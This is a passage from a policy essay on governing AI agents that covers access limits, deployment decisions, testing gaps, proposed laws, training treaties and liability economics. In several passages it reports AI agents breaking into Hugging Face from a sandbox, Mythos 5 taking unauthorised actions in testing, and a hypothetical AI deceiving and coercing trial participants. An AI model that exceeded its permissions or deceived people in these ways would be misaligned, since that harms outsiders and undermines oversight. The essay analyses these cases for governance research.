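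Uuk and colleagues had told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The favourable ratings are therefore weak evidence about limits that a company adopts voluntarily and can drop when a rival does. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey included few of the people who would have known the commercial pressures best. The survey has held up as a forecast. Web browsing and long tasks were on a list of capabilities to restrict in 2024, and by December 2026 a $20 subscription included them.

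A company that limits its agents more than its rivals do loses customers to them. Visa's identity rule applies to every agent that pays through Visa, so no developer loses customers to another by complying with it. Card networks also compete with each other, which could weaken their rules over time, but a network's rule should last longer than limits that one developer sets for itself.

### Boundaries that need no attention

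Defenders of access limits can reply that approval steps and spending caps are the wrong examples. Some boundaries do not depend on anyone's vigilance. If a password never enters the environment where an agent works, nobody can steal it from there. Anthropic stresses that this holds whether the trouble starts with a careless user, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker. Engineers therefore do not have to predict the cause or its probability.

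In the earlier example, suppose the company finds a boundary that keeps the loss from any failure at the original $10,000. The more reliable agent then has an expected loss of $1 per task, compared with $20 under the wider access. The company gets the whole benefit of the better agent, as long as the agent can still do the work within the boundary.

Consumer agents already have boundaries of this type. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse can use a customer's passwords without seeing them, and that a separate program has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. At many shops, Stripe gives Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the customer approved. The hidden passwords and single-use cards don't make Muse less useful, so competition gives Meta no reason to remove them, and Meta advertises both.

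Fixed boundaries can save effort. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic also offers a more tightly enclosed setup in which the agent can run unattended, without approvals. Commercial pressure favours limits like that. But people still have to set up a sandbox, and the anecdotal report that most users of coding agents don't have one suggests that many don't bother.

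Hiding a password from an agent protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. An agent with access to someone's email can still send a disastrous message. Similarly, the single-use card ensures that Muse pays only for the approved flight, but it doesn't ensure that the passenger can make the connection.

Agents that run unattended also get used more, and nobody is there to interrupt them. If a boundary cuts the expected loss per task to a fifth of what it was, and the company responds by running ten times as many tasks overnight, its total expected loss doubles.

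## Controlling deployment, and how far it has worked

Questions of deployment include how many people use an AI product, how many tasks they give it, and whether it should be on sale at all. Boundaries inside the product don't settle these questions. In 2026 AI companies answered most of them themselves, although several of their leaders asked governments to take over part of the job.

### Six decisions

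Putting a model to use takes a series of decisions, and a company can stop or turn back at most of them.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Its own risk assessment and its experience with earlier models |
| Testing | The developer, with any outside testers it invites | Scores on dangerous tasks, audits of the model's behaviour |
| Limited release | The developer, which vets the users | Test results, and who the applicants are and what they want the model for |
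| General release | The developer, within the law | Tests of the safeguards added for the public |
| Monitoring | The developer, or the business running the product | Records of use, incident reports, new techniques that outsiders publish |
| Withdrawal | The developer, or a government with the legal power | An incident, a worrying test result or a legal order |

The developer has a role in every row of the table, and in the United States it usually makes the final decision. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger oversight. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary.

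A company has the least evidence about a new model when its staff start using it, because nobody has experience with it yet and the company relies on tests it designed itself. VandeHei and Allen mention reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Withholding such a model protects the public from what customers might do with it, but the company's own staff and agents can still use it.

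Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on machines it controls and offers it over the internet can switch it off for everyone. This has already happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an announcement that the model had become unavailable and a later one that US export controls on it had ended. Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. So a government can already get a hosted model withdrawn, at least by using a law written for another purpose.

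California may go further and give outsiders a role in the last two decisions. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors at AI laboratories.

### What a test before release can miss

Most of this sequence depends on testing a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that such tests are becoming less informative. They use the term "model-level governance" for measures based on what a model can do by itself, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse requests and protecting its parameters. These measures work best if the developer can find out in advance what people will be able to do with the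 model. But users can add to its abilities without redoing the expensive training that produced it.

One way is to spend more on computing while the model works. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Suppose a model finds an exploitable flaw in a program once in 1,000 independent attempts, and each attempt costs $2. Testers who pay for 200 attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing a success, so they could easily report that the model can't do it. An attacker who spends $10,000 on 5,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

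Users can also build a better system around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code. Once the design of such a system is known, it spreads freely, even if the model itself is kept secure.

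The third source of added ability is material that testers don't have, such as a government's classified list of software flaws or data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would have. That research did not use secret data, and they admit that nobody can easily estimate the effect of material outsiders cannot see.

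Tools and restricted data are both forms of access. A test before release covers a model with one set of access, so the result may not hold after a customer connects the model to other tools or data. This seems to me the most useful part of the argument for anyone writing deployment rules, because it suggests that widening an agent's access should trigger a new test, just as changing the model does.

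Goemans and colleagues would have developers keep testing models after release, and ask a more specific question: what could an actor with given resources get out of this model in a given time? They also propose governing four other things:

- Systems: a business that builds a product on someone else's model would share responsibility for risk if the product can do much more than the model alone. Most products can't, and picking out the few that can is difficult.
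- Companies: regulators would look at a developer's reporting channels, safety committees and incentives, and might require it to register or obtain authorisation.
- Agents: rules would cover what people delegate to agents and how agents deal with each other, with access boundaries and a unique identity for each agent. Visa's agent-specific payment tokens already do a little of this.
- Cloud services: the companies that rent out computers would verify their customers and watch for signs of misuse or unusual bursts of computing.

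The cloud proposal is the least developed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge problems with privacy law, cost and confidential workloads, and they doubt that misuse would always use enough computing to be noticeable. The proposal would also miss small models running on household devices, which Zhou and Freeman's tests suggest could soon matter. Because all four layers will let some harm through, the paper adds resilience as a complement.

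One objection is that the model remains the main constraint, so controlling the best models might be enough. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models may still set the upper limit on what anyone can do. But they argue that as cheaply available abilities improve, more people can do something dangerous, even if that limit doesn't rise. They want to keep existing model-level governance and add to it.

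Suppose ability is scored from 0 to 100 and a dangerous task requires 60. The best restricted model scores 90, and a freely available one scores 50. Better tools that add 15 points to each would let anyone with the freely available model do the task, which the restricted model could already do. This argument works well for tasks of fixed difficulty. It is weaker for attacks on defenders who use the best models themselves, because the attacks get harder as the defenders' models improve.

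The paper doesn't measure the size of these gains against those from better models, and it calls for research on this. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind. A model developer might well want to share responsibility with the businesses that build on its models, though Google also rents out cloud computers and would have to do the monitoring.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a limited release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the model to a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, came with up to $100 million in usage credits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's capabilities,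 its first for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. This head start has lasting value because a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get a comparable model. Glasswing therefore used temporary nonproliferation to build resilience.

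On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The timing is consistent with either better safeguards or commercial pressure, and both could explain the change.

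Anthropic also expanded the vetted group, extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to the latest version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps most vetted customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On one science benchmark, the public version scores 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. The gap comes from tasks that trigger the safeguards, so most users lose very little. But the public release depends on those safeguards, since anyone who bypassed them would be using the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

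Glasswing delayed public access and gave defenders a strong tool first. Whether it made software safer depends on how many flaws software makers fixed before attackers had a similar tool, and the number of flaws found does not show that. Vetting users also did not control the model's own conduct. Mythos 5, which Anthropic never put on general sale, took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, and AISI is the kind of user that vetting would approve.

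### The EU and Singapore rules on agents

Anthropic could have chosen to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Binding rules would limit that discretion. The most prominent attempt at such rules is the European Union's AI Act, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is poorly suited to AI agents.

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. The classification depends mostly on a system's purpose, even though the damage an agent could do depends on what it can access. For example, an agent that buys supplies for an events company is probably not high-risk under the Act, however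 much money it can spend.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act rests on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the model's developer, the system's provider and the business that uses it. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money in the first trial, but did much better at Anthropic's offices with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO". The same system then ran at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

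The sums of money were trivial, but the experiment is a good warning against relying on release tests. The system had already passed something like a release test in a real office with real customers, and the result did not carry over to a different office, so a regulator who had examined the first deployment would have learned little about the second.

The Act does better with the underlying general-purpose models. Their developers have separate duties, which are heavier for models that pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice asks for extensive precautions against misuse. Goemans and colleagues note that the code also requires monitoring after release.

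European lawmakers proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents of this kind existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. They have since delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. So the criticism is about the Act's text and institutions, and there is no enforcement record to check it against. The delay at least leaves time to revise the categories. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as moving much more slowly than AI.

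In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its autonomy and access before using it, to make people accountable through checkpoints for human approval, to test and monitor the agent, and to inform its users. Its treatment of access suits the events company's agent much better than the EU's list of areas does. But the framework is voluntary, and its approval checkpoints may suffer from the same fatigue that Anthropic saw among its programmers.

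### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

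These proposals would change who makes several of the six decisions. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would also examine it. In a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei says the government should be able to block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

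To pace AI development, Amodei prefers blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than capping the computing used for research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the combination as close to "a license to train" and compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work on site. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day, but by Parekh's account it includes no government role or means of enforcement.

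The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

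Lifland's estimates are lower still, presumably because a company can keep working with its previous model while it waits. In his modelling, a 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which he estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the measures attracting the most attention would gain weeks or months, which is useful only if somebody has a plan for using that time.

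Other critics think the plan goes too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but new ones cannot. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb, are too high for businesses with many small custom models.

The objection is right that the same compliance cost weighs more heavily on a smaller company. A $20 million bill is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that spends $100 million. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in licensing. However, Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies and models, so most of the small custom models in Sacks's example would be exempt. The objection applies more strongly to a new company trying to reach the frontier.

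VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that people can download and modify. This is a fair reply to Sacks, but it also counts against Amodei, because a threshold high enough to spare the small businesses Sacks has in mind will also exempt some dangerous small models.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would not let a company escape liability by complying with the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because he thinks liability is vital but does not give companies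 the right incentives by itself.

### Harm before release, and weights nobody can recall

Rules that take effect at release come too late to prevent harm like the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's requirement to assess internal use would have covered the models involved, but it might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI believed its sandbox was secure. An embedded evaluator with the power to stop a test might have done more, particularly after the alert of June 27.

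A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the trained parameters), so it has to take all its precautions before then. For example, before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

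Without the filtering, the new model would have improved by 57.5 points, so the filtering took away about a sixth of the gain. General programming skill probably makes up for much of the missing material, since finding a flaw to exploit is a lot like finding one to fix. Filtering the training data has an advantage over the safeguards on Fable, because it leaves no separate filter for a user to switch off. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out.

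Moonshot published the weights on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This was twelve days after the model's first release, and from then on nobody could take it back. A longer interval would give outside testers more time, with little inconvenience to the people who eventually download the model. It would not help with flaws or abilities that users discover months later. Goemans and colleagues describe this problem, and once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

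Publishing a model also has benefits, which anyone writing a deployment rule should weigh. Hugging Face defended itself with an open Chinese model, and such examples are part of the case for strengthening defences instead of restricting models.

### Restraining training instead

If dangerous models are so hard to control once they exist, governments might do better to prevent their creation, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. It recommends that they keep that option open, but does not call for an immediate halt.

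Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only one cluster of a few chips. A government that wants to stop training therefore has to watch a small number of large data centres, but to contain a finished model it has to watch every small cluster that can run it.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no one could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Training produces copies across many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer might also secretly keep a copy, which would be easier than stealing one.

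Barnett therefore describes an international agreement that bans training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. States would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that undermined the threshold. Each state would let the others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under them despite deep distrust.

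Such a threshold would become less effective as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Estimates of this progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two at the faster rate. The plan therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, and limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips.

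The gains that Goemans and colleagues describe would also weaken it, because a model trained legally below the threshold could become more dangerous with more computing power or better tools after training. Barnett accepts that governments might then have to monitor how models are run, although the largest computing jobs would probably still need data centres that inspectors already watch.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Barnett agrees that restraint by one country would not last, so the plan relies heavily on verification. They differ on whether the major powers could agree to a pause. Lifland thinks governments should try to reach an agreement, and would pause AI research now to allow time for negotiations. Barnett's more modest recommendations, such as tracking chips and researching ways to monitor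 them, make sense even for someone who doubts that a treaty is possible, because they cost relatively little and some would also support Amodei's rules.

Barnett also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. The plan lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. But the paper's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop dangerous successors. Hashim and colleagues mention a November report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. If the models that sped up this work already meet the definition, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that could run them, which the plan was designed to avoid.

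## Economic models of liability for harm

Amodei's rules and Barnett's treaty both require officials to decide in advance what to restrict, such as chips, training runs or the use of a new model inside a company. If officials choose the wrong target, the rule may cost a lot and prevent little harm. Liability leaves the choice to the developer, which has a reason to pick whichever precaution prevents the most harm for the money.

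The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued at length for governing AI this way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says the main advantage is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe. His argument builds on an economic theory of accidents that predates AI agents by decades.

### The basic model

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A firm spends an amount x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h, so the expected harm is p(x)h and the total cost to society is:

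x + p(x)h

The best level of precaution, x*, minimizes this total. At x*, one more dollar of precaution reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x*)h = 1. If the firm spends less than x*, another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and if it spends more, the last dollar prevented less than that.

Suppose an accident involving a company's agent would do $10 million of damage to outsiders, and the company can choose among four levels of precaution.

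| Yearly spending on precautions | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $300,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $600,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $700,000 |

A company that never pays for harm to outsiders would spend nothing, because only the first column comes out of its budget. If courts make it pay the full $10 million for each accident, its expected cost is the last column, so it spends $300,000. Some accidents still happen, because preventing more of them would cost more than the harm they do.

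If the events company had to pay for the hotel rooms its agent cancelled, it would have a reason to look for a precaution that worked. It also knows its agent better than a judge does, so the court wouldn't need to know what the $300,000 buys.

The result assumes that the firm knows roughly how its spending changes the risk, that it cares only about expected cost, and that damages equal the harm. Nobody has measured p(x) for an AI developer, so the theory rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on AI data. Evidence from other kinds of accidents doesn't always favour liability. Shavell suggests that lawsuits may do little to make people drive more safely, because drivers already fear injury and prosecution.

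Liability also matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. People who never bought an AI agent cannot influence its developer in this way.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but under negligence it pays only if it failed to take "due care", a standard the court sets. Under the algebraic test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of the harm multiplied by its size.

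If the court sets due care at x*, strict liability and negligence produce the same precautions. Under negligence, a company in the table that spends $300,000 has taken due care and pays nothing more. If it spends only $100,000, it is liable for any accident, and its expected cost rises to $600,000. So it spends $300,000 under either rule. That leaves $200,000 of expected harm, which the company bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

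Who pays for the remaining harm affects how much a company uses its agents. Suppose each task is worth $2 to the company, due care costs $1, and the remaining risk to outsiders averages $3. Under negligence, a company that takes due care doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it gains $1 per task and runs as many tasks as it can, even though each one leaves society $2 worse off. Under strict liability, it would pay for that harm and lose $2 per task, so it would stop. This weakness of negligence is serious for AI agents because a company can have them run ten times as many tasks overnight.

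A court could in principle treat excessive use as negligence, but courts seldom do. Weil told AXRP that a court asks whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a court would probably ask how carefully a company deployed a model, but not whether it should have deployed one at all.

Negligence also requires more information. The court has to work out the right level of care and then establish what the company did, including things that leave little trace, such as how attentively its staff read monitoring alerts. If a company can't predict how much care the court will require, it may take too much.

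In 2024, Weil doubted that negligence liability would achieve much for AI, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. The incidents of 2026 make this view look somewhat too pessimistic. A court can easily recognise that leaving an internet connection open by mistake, or a published flaw unrepaired for weeks, is a failure to take care. Negligence would have been harder to prove for the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used, but strict liability would not have required a victim to prove it.

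American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development similarly. But courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell objects that this exempts common activities such as hunting and construction, no matter how dangerous they are. If courts keep the requirement, the use of AI agents could become too common for strict liability to apply. Training frontier models would probably still count as uncommon, since only a few companies do it.

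### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best where the firm understands the risk better than a regulator would. AI developers know more about their own models than most officials do, but they may not know enough, as OpenAI found with its sandbox. A developer who thinks a catastrophe is impossible will spend nothing to prevent it, however large the damages would be. Experience should soon correct such mistakes about common accidents, so the developer's superior knowledge is a better argument for liability there than for rare disasters.

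A large developer can pay for a hotel's empty rooms or a burnt building, and could probably pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Someone running an open-weight model at home might be unable to pay for even a moderate loss.

Many harms from AI would also never lead to a lawsuit, because nobody can trace them or because the victims don't notice them, as with some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. If victims successfully sue in only a quarter of cases, the company pays for a quarter of the harm on average. Shavell explains that courts can correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable, so a $1 million harm would lead to $4 million in damages. The correction fails for a leak that nobody discovers, because nobody sues and the company pays no damages.

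Liability is also hard to assign when it is unclear which company's model an attacker used. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so if three companies' models are equally likely to have been used, none of the three pays. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which each company would pay a third of the damages.

A regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, but courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012) finds that this gives negligence an inherent advantage over regulation in the cost of enforcement. Each lawsuit is expensive, though, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar for every dollar it delivers to victims. Lawsuits are therefore better suited to a single large loss, such as a $300,000 fire, than to many small ones, such as 10,000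 useless purchases of $200 each.

Shavell concludes that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, and that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. By these criteria, liability should handle the hotel's loss, while the risk of a catastrophe needs regulation as well.

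In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil accepts that some regulation could help, provided it doesn't displace liability. To be the centrepiece, though, liability has to influence companies that could never pay for the worst harm they might do.

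### A firm with $5 billion to lose

Suppose a $20 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected yearly harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so society would spend $20 million to save $50 million.

A firm with only $5 billion to lose would lose the same amount whether the harm was $5 billion or $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss only from $10 million to $5 million. Because the precaution costs $20 million, the firm doesn't take it.

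Under strict liability, the firm would need at least $20 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost, because 0.1% of $20 billion is $20 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive here. If a court would accept the precaution as due care, a firm that takes it owes nothing even if the harm occurs. The precaution then removes the firm's entire 0.2% chance of losing its assets, so $10 billion at stake is enough to make it worthwhile. A firm with $15 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, while the firm with $5 billion would not take it under either rule.

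A judgment-proof firm may also pursue a project that society would be better off without. Suppose this firm's project earns $30 million a year. The firm expects to profit because its own expected loss is only $10 million, but the total expected harm is $100 million, or $50 million with the precaution.

The largest AI developers have far more than $5 billion to lose, but the same problem arises with larger harms. A developer worth $500 billion ignores nine-tenths of a $5 trillion harm. The example leaves out that its managers also care about prison, disgrace and their own survival. Weil answers that destroying the world would be very bad for a company but many times worse for the world. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion could look attractive to a company that weighs only its own interests.

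A tax equal to the expected harm would solve the payment problem. The firm could afford $100 million a year, and the precaution would cut its tax bill by $50 million. But the government would have to estimate the probability of harm in advance. Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, told AXRP that this is much harder for AI than for carbon dioxide, because two models of the same size can pose very different risks, while every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. If officials could measure a model's risk that well, they could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it.

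### Punitive damages for near misses

Liability cannot compensate anyone for an irreversible catastrophe, so lawsuits can help with such harms only by changing what companies do beforehand.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk when they cause smaller harms, which they can still afford to pay for. Beyond compensating the victims for their losses, a court would award punitive damages that reflect how much worse the harm could have been.

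Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and perhaps a few hundred suffer ill effects. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but it couldn't have been sure that a failure would stay so small. The court would estimate what chance of a far worse outcome the developer should have recognised when it deployed the system. The break-in at Hugging Face is similar in some ways, since the damage was limited but agents willing to do that might have done much more harm elsewhere.

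In the earlier example, the firm can pay only $5 billion of a $50 billion harm. The harm has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so the unpaid $45 billion represents $90 million a year in expected harm that the firm ignores. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident. If courts add $900 million in punitive damages to each small accident, the firm's expected payments rise by the missing $90 million a year. If the $20 million precaution halves both risks, it cuts those payments from $100 million to $50 million, so the firm now takes it.

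This works only if small accidents are fairly likely. If their yearly chance were 0.5%, the punitive damages would have to be $18 billion, more than the firm could pay, so it would be judgment-proof again. Weil expects some near misses, for example from systems that try to gain power before they are capable enough to succeed. The approach can work even if few or no such accidents happen, as long as companies expect to pay for any that do. But Weil concedes that some catastrophes may come without enough warning, and would want other policies for those.

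A company might also eliminate the small accidents and leave the catastrophe just as likely. In the example, a filter that stopped only small accidents would save the firm $90 million a year in expected punitive damages. Weil recognises this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that the damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. That principle seems right, but to apply it a court would have to estimate the link between the accident and a possible catastrophe.

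Juries would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the $50 billion harm at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the right punitive damages are $900 million by the first estimate and $9 million by the second. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds that a regulator would be just as uncertain about the risk and would also have to know what to do about it. The second reply is stronger than the first, because juries could easily lean one way, either because the catastrophe seems far-fetched or because the defendant is rich.

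The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages increase with the number of danger signs on a checklist that are present. This would give juries less discretion, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs can be present to varying degrees.

The law is another obstacle, because American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement, although legislatures could change it. Shavell considers punitive damages generally harmful because they lead to excessive caution, but makes an exception where wrongdoers often escape liability. Weil in effect extends this exception to cases where those responsible escape liability because the harm is too large for them to pay for.

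### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead require the firm to insure against the full $50 billion. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy such cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

If the insurer can observe precautions and charges a fair price, the firm's annual premium is $100 million without the $20 million precaution and $50 million with it, so the firm takes the precaution. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium is the same either way. Compulsory insurance can then make the firm less careful, because it also covers the firm's own $5 billion and so removes the small incentive the firm had.

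Insurers would need a way to measure an agent's risk. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) suggest basing premiums partly on how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would estimate these qualities from the model's internal activity, but they have not tested the method. An agent's permissions are much easier to check than its goals, so insurers might start by charging more for an agent with a large budget or refusing to cover one without a spending cap. Access limits would then become a condition of insurance, and the insurer that set them would lose money if they failed.

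Weil would combine compulsory insurance with licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The developer could deploy the system if an insurer would sell it that cover at a price it could afford. A developer who dismisses the risk would therefore need the agreement of a more cautious insurer. Harvard's notice (2026) of a talk by Weil describes requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

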